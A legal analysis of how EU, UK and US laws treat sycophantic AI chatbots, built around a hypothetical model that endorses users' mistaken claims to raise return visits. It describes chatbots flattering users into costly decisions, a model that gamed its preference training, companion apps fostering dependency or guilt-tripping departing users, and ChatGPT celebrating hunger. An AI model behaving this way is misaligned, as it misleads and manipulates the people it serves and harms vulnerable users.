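To break Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act, a company must market, supply or use an AI system that employs a subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive technique. The technique must have the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must lead them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. There must also be a plausible causal link between the technique, the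 behaviour and the harm.

Flattery isn't subliminal in the European Commission's main sense, which concerns things like images that flash by too fast to notice. The Commission's reading of "purposefully manipulative" includes systems that learn to manipulate without any human intending it. One of its examples is a model that has "gamed" its training on human feedback, which is close to how preference training can produce flattery. A footnote to that example cites the paper *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* likewise concludes that the ban applies without an intention to manipulate. A court might still give "purposefully" more weight.

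Manipulation that is "merely incidental" is exempt if the provider has taken suitable precautions against any significant harm that is reasonably likely. The company that never noticed B's flattery would rely on this exception, but it would have to explain why it didn't test for a problem that became notorious in April 2025. The company whose staff saw the flattery and kept it because it brought extra visits would have trouble showing that it took any precautions.

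Flattery could also be a deceptive technique, a category that covers false or misleading information that has the effect of deceiving people and influencing their behaviour. The Commission makes allowance for hallucinations, particularly where the provider has warned users, built in safeguards and kept the system out of sensitive areas such as health. Like the FTC's similar excuse, this allowance does not fit B's additional endorsements well, because the company could have released A instead.

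The effect on behaviour must be substantial. In assessing this, the Commission draws on consumer law and starts from the average person, but it allows authorities to look at a specific individual when the manipulation is highly personalised. The individual assessment would suit a chatbot that tells each user something different.

Under the AI Act, the decision doesn't have to concern the product, and the person doesn't have to be a consumer. If the café owner signs a lease because B endorsed her figure of 50 customers a day, the lease counts. An enforcer would struggle to apply the directive to either her or the lease. The AI Act can therefore directly address the decision that harms the user, while consumer law more naturally covers decisions that bring the company revenue.

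### How serious the harm must be

Most ordinary flattery would not meet the last condition, significant harm. The harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. Factors in whether it is significant include how severe it is, how long it lasts, whether it is reversible, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are.

The man who misjudges his savings by four months has not suffered significant harm. The café owner, who loses $4,500 in her first 30 days, might have, especially if the money was most of her savings. A regulator couldn't rely only on adding up small losses across B's million users, as the FTC did with Orkin's customers. The Commission treats the number of people affected as relevant, but says the effects on individuals must always be "material and significant". Ibrahim and colleagues found a slight fall in flattered users' satisfaction with their social lives,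 which would probably not count as significant harm either.

Two of the Commission's examples concern companion chatbots. In the first, an app uses emotional cues to make users dependent on it and encourages addiction-like behaviour, with suicidal behaviour among the possible results. The Commission counts this as psychological harm under the ban. The ban doesn't cover the second app, whose human-like design makes it more appealing and keeps people more engaged, but which doesn't otherwise manipulate them in ways likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency. A regulator who had only the return figures for version B would therefore lose, because higher engagement isn't enough to breach the ban.

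Chatbots that encourage dangerous behaviour are much easier to fit within the ban. The Commission describes a well-being chatbot, built to promote healthy habits, that exploits some users' vulnerabilities and leads them to exercise excessively without rest or water. If serious illness is a foreseeable result and the provider hasn't taken suitable precautions, the ban applies even though the provider meant well. During the GPT-4o episode, ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger, which would raise a similar question if such answers were likely to make vulnerable users seriously ill.

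### Children, disability and loneliness

Article 5(1)(b) protects people who are easier to exploit because they are young or old, have a disability, or are in a particular social or economic position, such as extreme poverty. It also requires significant harm, but not proof that the system impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision, because people in these groups are already less able to protect themselves.

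The Commission's example closest to flattery is an AI system that simulates human emotions with children in a way that fosters unhealthy attachment and manipulates how long they use it. The Commission distinguishes this from efforts to engage children that respect their autonomy and don't lead to significant harm. A chatbot that praises a child's essay too generously would be permitted, but one that keeps telling a 13-year-old that her friends don't deserve her and that she should talk to it instead might be prohibited.

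The list of vulnerabilities leaves a large gap for adults. Disability means a long-term impairment, so it may not cover someone in a first, brief episode of mania. The Commission also excludes loneliness, because anyone can be lonely and loneliness isn't a specific social or economic situation. It notes that exploiting lonely people may still break Article 5(1)(a), but an enforcer would then also have to prove that the practice impaired the person's decision.

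### Harm that builds up over long conversations

Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, accepts that the Act covers harm that accumulates over time, but doubts it will prevent harm from prolonged conversations, in which a chatbot might reinforce someone's bad state of mind for weeks, months or years through exchanges that each seem insignificant. He worries most about chatbots that people use for therapy. One of his examples is a British man who planned to kill the Queen, and whose chatbot reassured him that he wasn't mad and would succeed.

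Krook also criticises the Act's reliance on transparency. A chatbot's provider must let people know that they are talking to an AI, but people can become closely attached to a chatbot even when they know what it is. He cites evidence that such labels may increase trust. Cheng and colleagues' experiment suggests that labels reduce trust, but it supports his view that they offer little protection.

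The Commission's guidelines partly answer Krook's criticism. They list cumulative effects among the factors that make harm significant, and they let an authority act before harm appears if it is reasonably likely, as with addiction-like behaviour. But they don't make the causal link easier to prove. They exclude harm from causes outside the system that the provider couldn't foresee or control, such as a user's depression caused by events in his own life. To show that a year of conversations harmed someone, an enforcer would have to separate the chatbot's influence from the effects of a divorce, a lost job or an existing illness. Krook's doubt therefore seems justified in practice, even though the law covers harm that builds up slowly.

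### Version B under both laws

An authority can use both laws against the same conduct. The table gives a rough assessment of version B as released and of three variants.

| Version B | Consumer directive | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| As released, with no promise of candour | Arguable, as a misleading omission or under the general clause | Probably lawful, because significant harm is unlikely |
| Advertised as correcting users' mistakes | Probably misleading | Probably lawful, for the same reason |
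| Sold as a companion, with praise used to sell annual plans to grieving users | Strong case for undue influence | Prohibited only if the dependence or financial loss is serious |
| Known to encourage self-starvation in users with eating disorders | Possible, but the directive protects economic interests rather than health | Strong case, especially if the company took no precautions |

In the first two rows, the difference comes mostly from the AI Act's higher threshold for harm. The European Commission acknowledges that consumer law has no such threshold. In the last row, the AI Act is the better tool because an enforcer could focus on the danger to health without linking it to a decision about the product.

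Both laws could fail to help the café owner. The directive doesn't protect her if she was asking on behalf of her business. The AI Act does, but if she noticed the mistake after a week, having lost $1,050, an authority would probably not consider the harm significant.

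## Do design rules written for online platforms reach chatbots?

The EU's Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms and search engines, also bans manipulative design. The ban protects business users as well as consumers and doesn't require significant harm, so its wording could help the café owner where the other two laws might not. But the EU adopted the act in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, and designed it mainly for services that show people what others have posted.

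### The ban on manipulative interfaces

Article 25 of the Act forbids an online platform to design or run its interface in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. Its examples concern buttons and pop-ups, such as asking again for a choice the user has already made, or making it harder to leave a service than to join. The ban is broader than these examples, and the European Commission used it against X's "verified" badges. The Act also defines an interface as any software, including websites and apps, which makes it harder for a company to argue that the ban covers only buttons and pop-ups.

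Article 25 applies only to online platforms, meaning services that store information for their users and spread it to the public at their request. A chatbot replying privately to one person doesn't meet that definition, because it isn't spreading information to the public as Reddit does when it publishes a user's post.

Article 25 also excludes practices that the consumer directive or EU data protection law already covers. The directive plausibly covers how a chatbot answers consumers, so even a platform could argue that Article 25 doesn't apply when its chatbot flatters them. Whether that argument succeeds depends partly on whether "covered" means everything the directive could apply to or only what it prohibits. The directive doesn't protect business users, however. If a social network built version B into its app and the café owner asked it about her break-even point, Article 25 might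 protect her even if it didn't protect the man saving for a family car.

### Platform, search engine or neither?

The European Commission answered this question for ChatGPT on 31 August 2026, when it designated the service a very large online search engine. The Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives the threshold for designation as 45 million average monthly users in the EU. OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million such users for ChatGPT's search function alone.

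According to Search Engine Journal, the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it responds to prompts, including by searching the web. The law firm Burges Salmon explains that Reddit and Roblox became very large online platforms on the same day because they let users spread content to the public. *Between Search and Platform* (2026) argues that ChatGPT mixes the two categories, with its custom applications as the platform-like part.

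The label matters for flattery because Article 25, the Act's ban on manipulative design, binds platforms and not search engines. ChatGPT is now under the Act's strictest tier of supervision, but its status as a search engine doesn't bring it under the ban. A chatbot inside a social network is easier to reach. Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* cites a Commission source who said the conclusion would have been different if ChatGPT had been part of a social network, as Grok is part of X. Article 25 could therefore apply to a flattering model in one app but not to the same model in another.

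Many companion apps are probably neither platforms nor search engines, unless they let users publish the characters they create. Negreiro and Anaç (2026), writing for the European Parliament's research service, note that the EU has no specific framework for AI companions, though the Act may apply to some. The campaign group CCDH (2026) wants the EU to add "online chatbots" as a separate category when it reviews the Act in 2027.

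### The duty to look for systemic risks

Designation brings other duties, which OpenAI must meet by January 2027. It has to assess the systemic risks from its service and algorithms, including harm to minors and to users' physical and mental well-being, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. It must also pay for independent audits. Fines for a breach can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

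These duties could apply to flattery without anyone having to prove that a particular user was deceived. A company that never noticed what its model was doing could argue under the AI Act that the manipulation was incidental, but under the systemic-risk rules, failing to examine a foreseeable risk is itself a breach. However, the company in the two-version example has only a million users, far below the threshold for these rules.

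It isn't certain that the duties extend to ordinary conversation. Someone who asks ChatGPT whether she was right to shout at her sister will usually get an answer without any web search. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) compares ChatGPT with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not its private messages. But the paper also points out that OpenAI must assess "related systems", which may include the chat function. I think that is the better reading, since the same model writes the answer whether or not it searches first.

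Designation also gives approved researchers a right to request data for studying systemic risks. They might ask for the kind of results that Nguyen, Meyer and Levine listed as unknown, such as results from tests of whether flattery improves retention. OpenAI could object that the data include trade secrets.

The Commission has already used the systemic-risk rules against designs that keep people on social networks. In 2024 TikTok agreed to withdraw from the EU a programme that gave people points, exchangeable for vouchers, for watching videos and inviting friends. In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's main app was addictive by design, citing its infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations. It criticised TikTok for disregarding signs of compulsive use, including how often people opened the app and how long minors spent on it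 at night. TikTok can respond to the preliminary finding before any final decision.

A chatbot company that counts return visits has similar data. But version B's small gain in return visits is weak evidence of compulsion, because the extra visits could come from people who open the app once a day. The Commission would want to see how version B affects the heaviest users.

### What the Digital Fairness Act would change

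On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the 2005 consumer directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions, so it is not yet law. If they adopt it as drafted, it will apply 12 months after it enters into force.

Article 10 of the proposal uses similar language to the platform rule but is not limited to platforms. It would forbid any trader to run an online interface in a way "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers", or likely to otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) points out that this closes the gap deliberately left in Article 25. The ban comes with a list of designs that are always unfair, which the Commission could add to without new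 legislation.

The proposal would settle two points that are now open to argument. It confirms that continuing to use a service is a transactional decision, and it recognises that personal circumstances can make someone vulnerable (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*). An enforcer could then treat B's extra return visits as decisions the law protects, without relying on the Commission's non-binding guidance, but would still have to show that flattery caused them.

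A company that offers a chatbot to consumers would be a trader with an online interface, so the general ban should apply to it. The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026) lists social media, online shops, streaming, booking sites and games among the services affected, but not chatbots. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, says the proposal deals with AI agents that act on people's behalf. That is more relevant to a chatbot that books a hotel for someone than to one that praises her business plan. It is uncertain whether a court would treat a chatbot's answers as part of the interface.

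The proposal would also make "addictive design" a term in EU legislation for the first time, according to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026). Among other measures, it would let users switch off features such as endless scrolling. Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser at EDRi, objects that the proposal leaves too much of the work to users. Her objection is especially strong for flattery, because people can see that a feed never ends and decide to stop, but a user who doesn't know that her chatbot is flattering her has no reason to look for the setting.

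The Commission's other proposal, the KIDS Act of 17 September 2026, explicitly covers chatbots. Providers of AI companions and general chatbots open to minors would have to avoid features that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". By default, they also could not reuse information from a minor's earlier conversations, except where safety requires it. OpenAI found that memory sometimes made flattery worse, so this rule might indirectly reduce flattery.

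Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, notes that consistently agreeable replies can make a chatbot feel like a friend, and that this behaviour can come from training, which the proposal doesn't expressly address. The proposal would clearly target a chatbot that tells a lonely 14-year-old every evening that only it understands her, but probably not one that calls her wrong chemistry answer brilliant, because poor feedback on homework doesn't simulate a relationship.

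### The UK's Online Safety Act

The Online Safety Act 2023 has no general ban on manipulative interfaces. As passed, it covers services where users can come across each other's content, search services and providers of pornography. The regulator, Ofcom, explained in November 2024 that this includes chatbots that search several websites, as well as services where users share chatbots they have made. A companion chatbot that talks privately to one person falls outside these categories if it neither searches the web nor produces pornography.

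For a chatbot covered by the Act, the main duties concern illegal content and content harmful to children. Flattery is usually neither. Services must protect children from content that promotes eating disorders, so the Act could cover affirmations that celebrate hunger, but because of what they encourage, not because they please the user. The Act comes closest to addressing engagement in its rules on children's risk assessments. Services with user-generated content must consider features that affect how much children use the service, and the Act gives autoplay as an example.

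Tech Policy Press' *Intimate Functionality* cites the lack of a provision on AI companions as one reason the British government has promised new rules. These would require chatbots to keep under-18s away from sexual role-play and "similar intimate functionalities". The law firm CMS reports that ministers have not yet announced wider measures on chatbots, and that critics think a rule about sexual or romantic chatbots will miss general companion apps that foster dependency. A chatbot that acts as a platonic friend and agrees with everything the user says would be one such app. For now, a British case about flattery of adults would have a better chance under the consumer law that the CMA enforces.

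### American claims that social media is addictive by design

The United States has no equivalent of the Digital Services Act, so the pressure there has come from lawsuits. The plaintiffs focused on design because a federal statute, Section 230, generally protects platforms from liability for what other people post, but a company chooses its own notifications and endless feeds.

Juries decided two such cases against Meta within two days in March 2026. In New Mexico, jurors found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection act by misleading people about how safe its apps were for children, and set civil penalties of $375 million. In Los Angeles, a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million, half of it punitive, to a young woman who said their apps had addicted her as a child. Both companies said they would appeal. The Los Angeles case is closer to a claim about engagement-driven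 flattery because it concerned addiction, while the New Mexico case was largely about false assurances and child exploitation.

In the largest case, more than fifty attorneys general accused Meta of building features into Instagram and Facebook that drive compulsive use by children and teenagers, and of misleading the public about the risks, according to the California Attorney General. The trial opened in federal court in California on 18 August 2026. Eight days later, before a verdict, the parties announced a settlement, subject to the court's approval.

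Reports of the sum differ because they count different things:

| Figure | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| $12.2 billion | The least Meta will pay the states in the joint settlement |
| $17.1 billion | The most it will pay them, if other social media companies accept similar terms |
| About $18 billion | The $17.1 billion plus a separate agreement with Texas |
| $942 million | Probably the Texas agreement alone |

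The first two figures come from the Minnesota Attorney General (2026), and AEI's *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) explains the third. The last row is inferred from the sum of $17.1 billion and $942 million, which is just over $18 billion. Newsday compares the $18 billion with Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion, of which it is about 9%. EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) notes that thousands of lawsuits by individuals and school districts continue.

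The best-known design term in Meta's settlement with states is a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18, reported in ABC7 New York's *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026). The Oregon Attorney General's *Attorney General Dan Rayfield Announces Landmark Settlement* (2026) says more broadly that the deal requires Meta to "rebuild core parts" of both apps around young users' safety.

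Meta pays up to $4.9 billion more if TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube accept similar terms, probably because it loses less from the changes if teenagers can't move to a rival that hasn't made them. Chatbot makers face the same problem. A company that replaced version B with version A would lose 10,000 visits a day, and some users might go to a competitor whose chatbot still flatters them.

### How far the analogy goes

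Most of the features in these cases have counterparts in chatbots, and a company could remove several of those counterparts without changing the substance of any answer.

| On social media | In a chatbot | Removable without changing the answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Notifications | Messages from a companion while the user is away | Yes |
| Points for watching videos | Rewards for logging in every day | Yes |
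| No limit on a teenager's time | The same | Yes |
| Endless scrolling | A last line hinting at something more | Mostly, by cutting the line |
| A feed ranked by likely engagement | A model trained on approval, or chosen for return visits | No |

Flattery belongs in the last row. A regulator can order an app to stop after two hours regardless of what its users read. Suppose a teenager puts five mistaken claims an hour to version B and normally uses it for three hours. B endorses 4.5 of the 15 claims on average. A two-hour limit would reduce that to three, as would switching her to version A with no limit. But the limit also takes away an hour of useful answers, and B still endorses 30% of her mistaken claims in the remaining two hours. Time limits suit products whose harm comes from overuse, but they are a poor remedy for bad advice, because one wrong answer about a lease or a medicine can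 do damage in the first minute.

The ranked feed is the most useful comparison. A recommendation system is a rough counterpart of preference training because it picks the posts that people are likely to watch. When the European Commission objected to TikTok's recommendations, it didn't have to say which videos TikTok should show. A regulator could likewise object to developers choosing between chatbot versions by how often users return, without dictating any particular reply. That would address a company whose managers want more agreement because it brings people back, but it would do little about flattery that comes from raters' preferences.

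Chatbots also differ from feeds because the maker supplies the answer rather than arranging other people's posts. This makes Section 230 a weaker defence for the maker and removes one reason for keeping content out of the case. But an enforcer who challenges the answers has to say what is wrong with them, which a case against infinite scroll does not require. Somebody has to establish the right answer, which is possible for the café's break-even point but often not for a poem. American courts also treat rules about the content of speech more strictly than rules about a product's functions, and they already disagree about which category a personalised feed falls into.

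## Which chatbot laws address flattery directly?

Under general laws, courts decide whether flattery is deceptive, unfair or manipulative. Some American states have now written statutes that explicitly mention flattery or excessive praise. Washington's and New York's take effect on 1 January 2027, and California's flattery clause on 1 July 2027, so no company has had to comply with them yet. All three are mainly meant to protect children. An earlier California bill, which the governor vetoed in 2025, came closer to describing a chatbot that endorses mistakes.

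### The clause California rejected

AB 1064 would have stopped companies from offering a companion chatbot to anyone under 18 unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of certain behaviour. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 1064* (2025) lists this behaviour, which includes encouraging self-harm, engaging in erotic conversation, and putting "validation of the user's beliefs, preferences, or desires" ahead of the facts or the child's safety.

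Suppose a 15-year-old plans a cake stall that costs $60 to rent. She expects to make $1.50 on each cake and tells a chatbot that she will break even at 30 cakes. The right figure is 40. If the chatbot has the right figure but answers "Yes, 30" to please her, it has done what the clause describes, even if it offers no praise. The company's reasons for building the chatbot that way wouldn't matter.

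The difficulty is the phrase "foreseeably capable". Version A endorses 20% of mistaken claims and version B endorses 30%. Unless A endorses them only when it lacks the correct information, both versions are capable of the prohibited behavior, and so is a model that does it once in a thousand conversations. Replacing B with A would cut false endorsements by a third, but the company's product would still be illegal.

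In his veto message, included in the California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025), Governor Gavin Newsom called the interactions the bill targeted "abhorrent". But he thought the restrictions were so broad that they might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors using these products, and he wanted teenagers to learn to use AI safely. He didn't single out the clause on validation, but his argument fits it well because a model that never sides with a mistaken user is probably much harder to build than one that refuses sexual conversations.

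A coalition led by the Computer & Communications Industry Association criticized the clause. It argued that deciding whether an answer puts a user's beliefs above accuracy is "highly subjective and context dependent", and that many topics have no verifiable answer. It added that some replies to children should take their beliefs into account, as when a seven-year-old asks about Santa Claus. The Santa example shows that the clause needed an exception. The complaint about subjectivity is weaker in the cake stall example, where anyone can check the arithmetic.

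### The first companion laws

The two companion chatbot laws already in force don't restrict flattery. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which Governor Newsom approved on 13 October 2025, requires companies to have a protocol for conversations about suicide and to tell users that a chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person might think it was. Companies must also send users they know are minors a reminder every three hours to take a break. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) explains that anyone injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

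New York's first law, which took effect on 5 November 2025, requires a suicide protocol. Companies must also tell every user that they are not talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that (Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025)). Judging by Cheng and colleagues' experiment with labelled replies, these notices probably do little to counter flattery.

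The two laws define a companion differently. California's definition covers a chatbot that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs. New York's requires a system designed to simulate a human-like relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. The law firm Baker McKenzie considers New York's definition narrower. A general assistant that remembers its users but never asks how they feel could count as a companion in California but not in New York.

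### Washington and Oregon

Washington and Oregon enacted their companion chatbot laws in March 2026, and both take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) notes that both laws restrict manipulative engagement techniques, unlike California's SB 243.

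The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) requires a company that knows a user is a minor, or directs its chatbot at minors, to take reasonable measures to prevent techniques that cause the chatbot to "engage in or prolong an emotional relationship" with the user. The law's eight examples include "excessive praise designed to foster emotional attachment or prolong use". Another is simulating guilt or loneliness when a user wants to leave, which resembles the farewell messages that De Freitas and colleagues recorded. The list is not exhaustive, so an enforcer could challenge a new tactic that has the same effect on the relationship.

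Reason Foundation's *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* criticises "excessive praise" as a subjective standard. The word "designed" narrows the standard considerably, because a company can defend itself by showing it never intended the praise to create attachment or prolong use. But this defence also helps a company that didn't look into why its chatbot was so popular.

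A violation of Washington's companion chatbot law automatically counts as an unfair or deceptive act under the state's consumer protection act, so an enforcer doesn't have to weigh injury against benefits as the FTC would. Private plaintiffs can sue too, as the title of Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* indicates, but the consumer protection act limits private suits to people injured in their business or property. That might include a teenager who bought an expensive subscription, but probably not one who became lonelier.

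### California's second attempt

In June 2026, California's next bill, SB 1119, contained the most precise definition of engagement-driven flattery in any of these texts. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, the bill defined "sycophantic" as validating a user's preferences or desires "for the primary purpose or effect of optimizing engagement". A chatbot was "excessively sycophantic" if this validation was likely to substantially impair the user's autonomy, decision-making or choice, a test taken from California's definition of a dark pattern.

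Because the draft said "purpose or effect", a company could not have escaped liability just by showing that nobody had planned the flattery. But an enforcer would have had to prove that the validation mainly served engagement and that it was likely to impair the child's judgement, both of which are difficult to measure.

Legislators dropped both definitions. Adam's Law, which Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop a companion chatbot from using "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context" with a child. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the text. Under this wording, a chatbot can call a good essay excellent but probably can't call a careless one a work of genius. A prosecutor doesn't have to show why the company allowed the praise or that it kept anyone talking.

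The change also has a drawback. "Validating" in the June draft could have included agreeing with a child's mistake, but "praise or flattery" ordinarily suggests compliments, so the reply "Yes, 30" might fall outside the final law. If Rathje and colleagues are right about one-sided facts, a law about compliments may miss the most misleading part of flattery.

Other parts of Adam's Law could indirectly reduce flattery or exposure to it. Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, a company must assess the risks to children and take reasonable steps to reduce them. By default, the chatbot must not carry information from one conversation to the next, although the rules are looser for 16- and 17-year-olds. Sessions are limited to one hour and total use to two hours a day, and only a parent can change these settings. The law also bans dark patterns, but only in the design of the safety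 features and controls it requires. Without that limit, the ban might cover a model's tendency to agree, because the law defines a dark pattern as a "design choice", while California's privacy statute refers to a "user interface".

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. Children who suffer actual harm, or their parents, can sue for damages over several of the law's duties, including the one on flattery. Financial harm must exceed $1,000, so the 15-year-old would have no claim if she lost $15 on her cakes. Emotional harm must amount to serious distress.

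Adam's Law also removes SB 243's special rules for minors. The replacement rules are delayed until July 2027, but the removal is not. Since California statutes normally take effect on 1 January, the reminders for children to take a break may lapse for six months.

### New York's ban on flattery

New York's law has the most direct clause on flattery. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, as LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. The law lists 12 "unsafe AI companion features" that companies may not provide to minors, including one that generates "outputs that engage in flattery or sycophancy with the user". The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) doesn't define "flattery" or "sycophancy", or require the flattery to be excessive. It applies "at any point" in an interaction.

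Although the law's title refers to companions, it covers any generative AI system that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses" in ordinary language, including general assistants such as ChatGPT. The main exceptions are customer service, research and technical tools that can't discuss anything else, and systems that businesses use internally.

Read literally, the law could prohibit a chatbot from telling a 17-year-old that he has asked a great question. It also bars a chatbot from presenting an answer as its personal opinion, so "I think your poem is lovely" could break two rules. A company could respond that the law targets design features and that a single compliment isn't one. The attorney general could use her power to issue regulations to define flattery more sensibly. Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) says that Attorney General Letitia James's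 office helped write the bill.

Only the attorney general can sue under the law. The penalty is up to $25,000 per violation, and a court can also order a company to pay damages, give up its profits, and destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. Levy (2026) adds in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that the company might have to shut the chatbot down.

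### The American laws compared

| Law | Who is protected | Conduct | Purpose or effect | Who can sue, and for how much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 1064 (vetoed in 2025) | Minors using companion chatbots | Putting validation above accuracy or the child's safety | Neither; a foreseeable capability was enough | Attorney general, and children who suffered harm |
| California SB 243 (in force) | Everyone, with extra rules for known minors | No rule on flattery | Does not apply | Anyone injured, for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
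| Washington HB 2225 (1 January 2027) | Known minors, and users of companions directed at minors | Excessive praise | Purpose of creating attachment or prolonging use, plus an effect on an emotional relationship | Attorney general and private plaintiffs, under the consumer protection act |
| New York S9051B (1 January 2027) | Minors, and anyone whose age the company hasn't checked | Flattery or sycophancy by companions and general assistants | Neither | Attorney general, for up to $25,000 per violation plus other remedies |
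| California SB 1119 (1 July 2027) | Minors, and anyone whose age the company hasn't determined, when using companions | Excessive praise or flattery | Neither; the test is whether it is disproportionate to the context | Prosecutors, for up to $5,000 or $15,000 per child per violation; children who suffer harm, for actual damages |

In Washington, a company that doesn't know its users' ages has no duty to limit praise unless its chatbot is directed at minors. Reason Foundation worries that companies could respond to age rules by collecting too much personal information or restricting everyone to be safe.

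New York and California reverse the incentive by requiring a company to treat a user as a child until it has established her age. In New York, the company can't simply take a user's word that she is an adult. The café owner could therefore get candid answers about her break-even point until she proves her age, after which the company could legally start flattering her. Once a company has properly established that a user is an adult, the flattery clauses in New York and California no longer protect her, and Washington's protects her only if the chatbot is directed at minors.

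The laws also differ in strictness. Washington and California require reasonable measures, so a company that tests its model and corrects the problems it finds has a defence if the model still occasionally flatters a user. New York's clause has no such qualification. Companies would be safer there with a model that hardly praises teenagers at all, but a cautious company might then remove encouragement that can help a struggling pupil along with the flattery.

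### China's draft rules and the EU's proposal

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, has concentrated on dependence. In December 2025 it sought comment on draft rules for AI services that imitate human personality and interact with people emotionally. The draft would bar providers from designing these services to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce addiction, and from using emotional traps to lead users into unreasonable decisions. It would also require a reminder after two hours of continuous use.

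These provisions protected adults as well as children. The rule on design goals depended on a company's purpose, so it would have applied to one whose managers set out to make users dependent. The rule on unreasonable decisions was closer to the café owner's situation, although a court or regulator would have had to treat the chatbot's agreement as a trap. A consultation draft is not binding, so it shows the regulator's approach rather than companies' present duties.

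The rule on emotional dependence in the EU's proposed KIDS Act, by contrast, is based on the likely effect on minors, so a company could break it without intending to. A false answer about cakes would not be enough to break the rule.

### Version B in Washington and New York

Suppose version B is a general assistant with memory, and the company knows that 1,000 of its users in each state are teenagers. Each teenager makes one mistaken claim to B a week. B endorses 300 of the claims, and A would have endorsed 200.

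Washington's clause would probably not apply to most of B's 300 answers. Many simply agree, such as "Yes, 30", which isn't praise. If B says, "Yes, 30, and you're a born entrepreneur," an enforcer can argue that the praise is excessive, but must also show that it was "designed" to create attachment or prolong use. This is easiest to show if managers asked for a more agreeable assistant to bring people back, and hardest if nobody noticed the change. If staff saw the flattery and kept it for the extra visits, the company would say that it tolerated the praise but didn't design it.

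Even the company whose managers wanted more flattery has another defence. The praise must be part of a technique that starts or prolongs an emotional relationship, and help with a cake stall may not involve such a relationship. The case would be much stronger if the user were a lonely teenager who talked to B every night.

In New York, whether the company broke the law doesn't depend on its motives. The main question is whether "sycophancy" includes agreeing with a false claim. Researchers use the word that way, and a court would have good reason to do the same, since the statute lists sycophancy separately from flattery. Under that reading, all 300 answers could be violations, except those where B was itself mistaken about the facts. If each answer counted as a separate violation, the maximum penalty would be $7.5 million a week.

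A's 200 endorsements could also cost the company up to $5 million a week, with the same exception for honest mistakes. New York's clause would give the company a reason to prefer A, but wouldn't make clear when A was good enough. Washington's clause would probably not restrict A or most of B's false agreement.

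## When must a regulator prove intent, and how could it?

A company can break most general consumer laws, like New York's ban on flattery, without intending to. Its state of mind mainly affects how much it pays, whether its executives are personally liable and how a judge or jury sees the case.

### What the laws require

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026 under the state's consumer protection act, among other laws. According to the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), the state doesn't need to prove intent to show deception, but it can obtain a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation only if the violation was "willful". The act counts a violation as willful if the company "knew or should have known" that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. A company that never checked its model for flattery could therefore have to pay the penalty if a careful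 company would have checked.

Suppose a Florida court finds that the maker of version B committed 1,000 violations. If the company had no reason to know, the court could order it to stop and compensate customers but could not impose the penalty. If it should have known, the maximum penalty would be $10 million.

| Law | State of mind needed for a violation | State of mind needed for more |
|---|---|---|
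| FTC Act | None | For refunds after an FTC order, a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent |
| Florida's consumer protection act | None | For civil penalties, the company knew or should have known |
| EU consumer directive | None for an order to stop | Varies by country |
| EU AI Act | None if the system has the effect of distorting behaviour; otherwise that must be its objective | Intent or negligence is one factor in setting the fine |
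| Washington HB 2225 | Praise "designed" to create attachment or prolong use | No higher tier in the chatbot law itself |
| New York S9051B | None | The same maximum whatever the motive |
| California SB 1119 | None, but the company must have failed to take reasonable measures | $5,000 per child if negligent, $15,000 if intentional |
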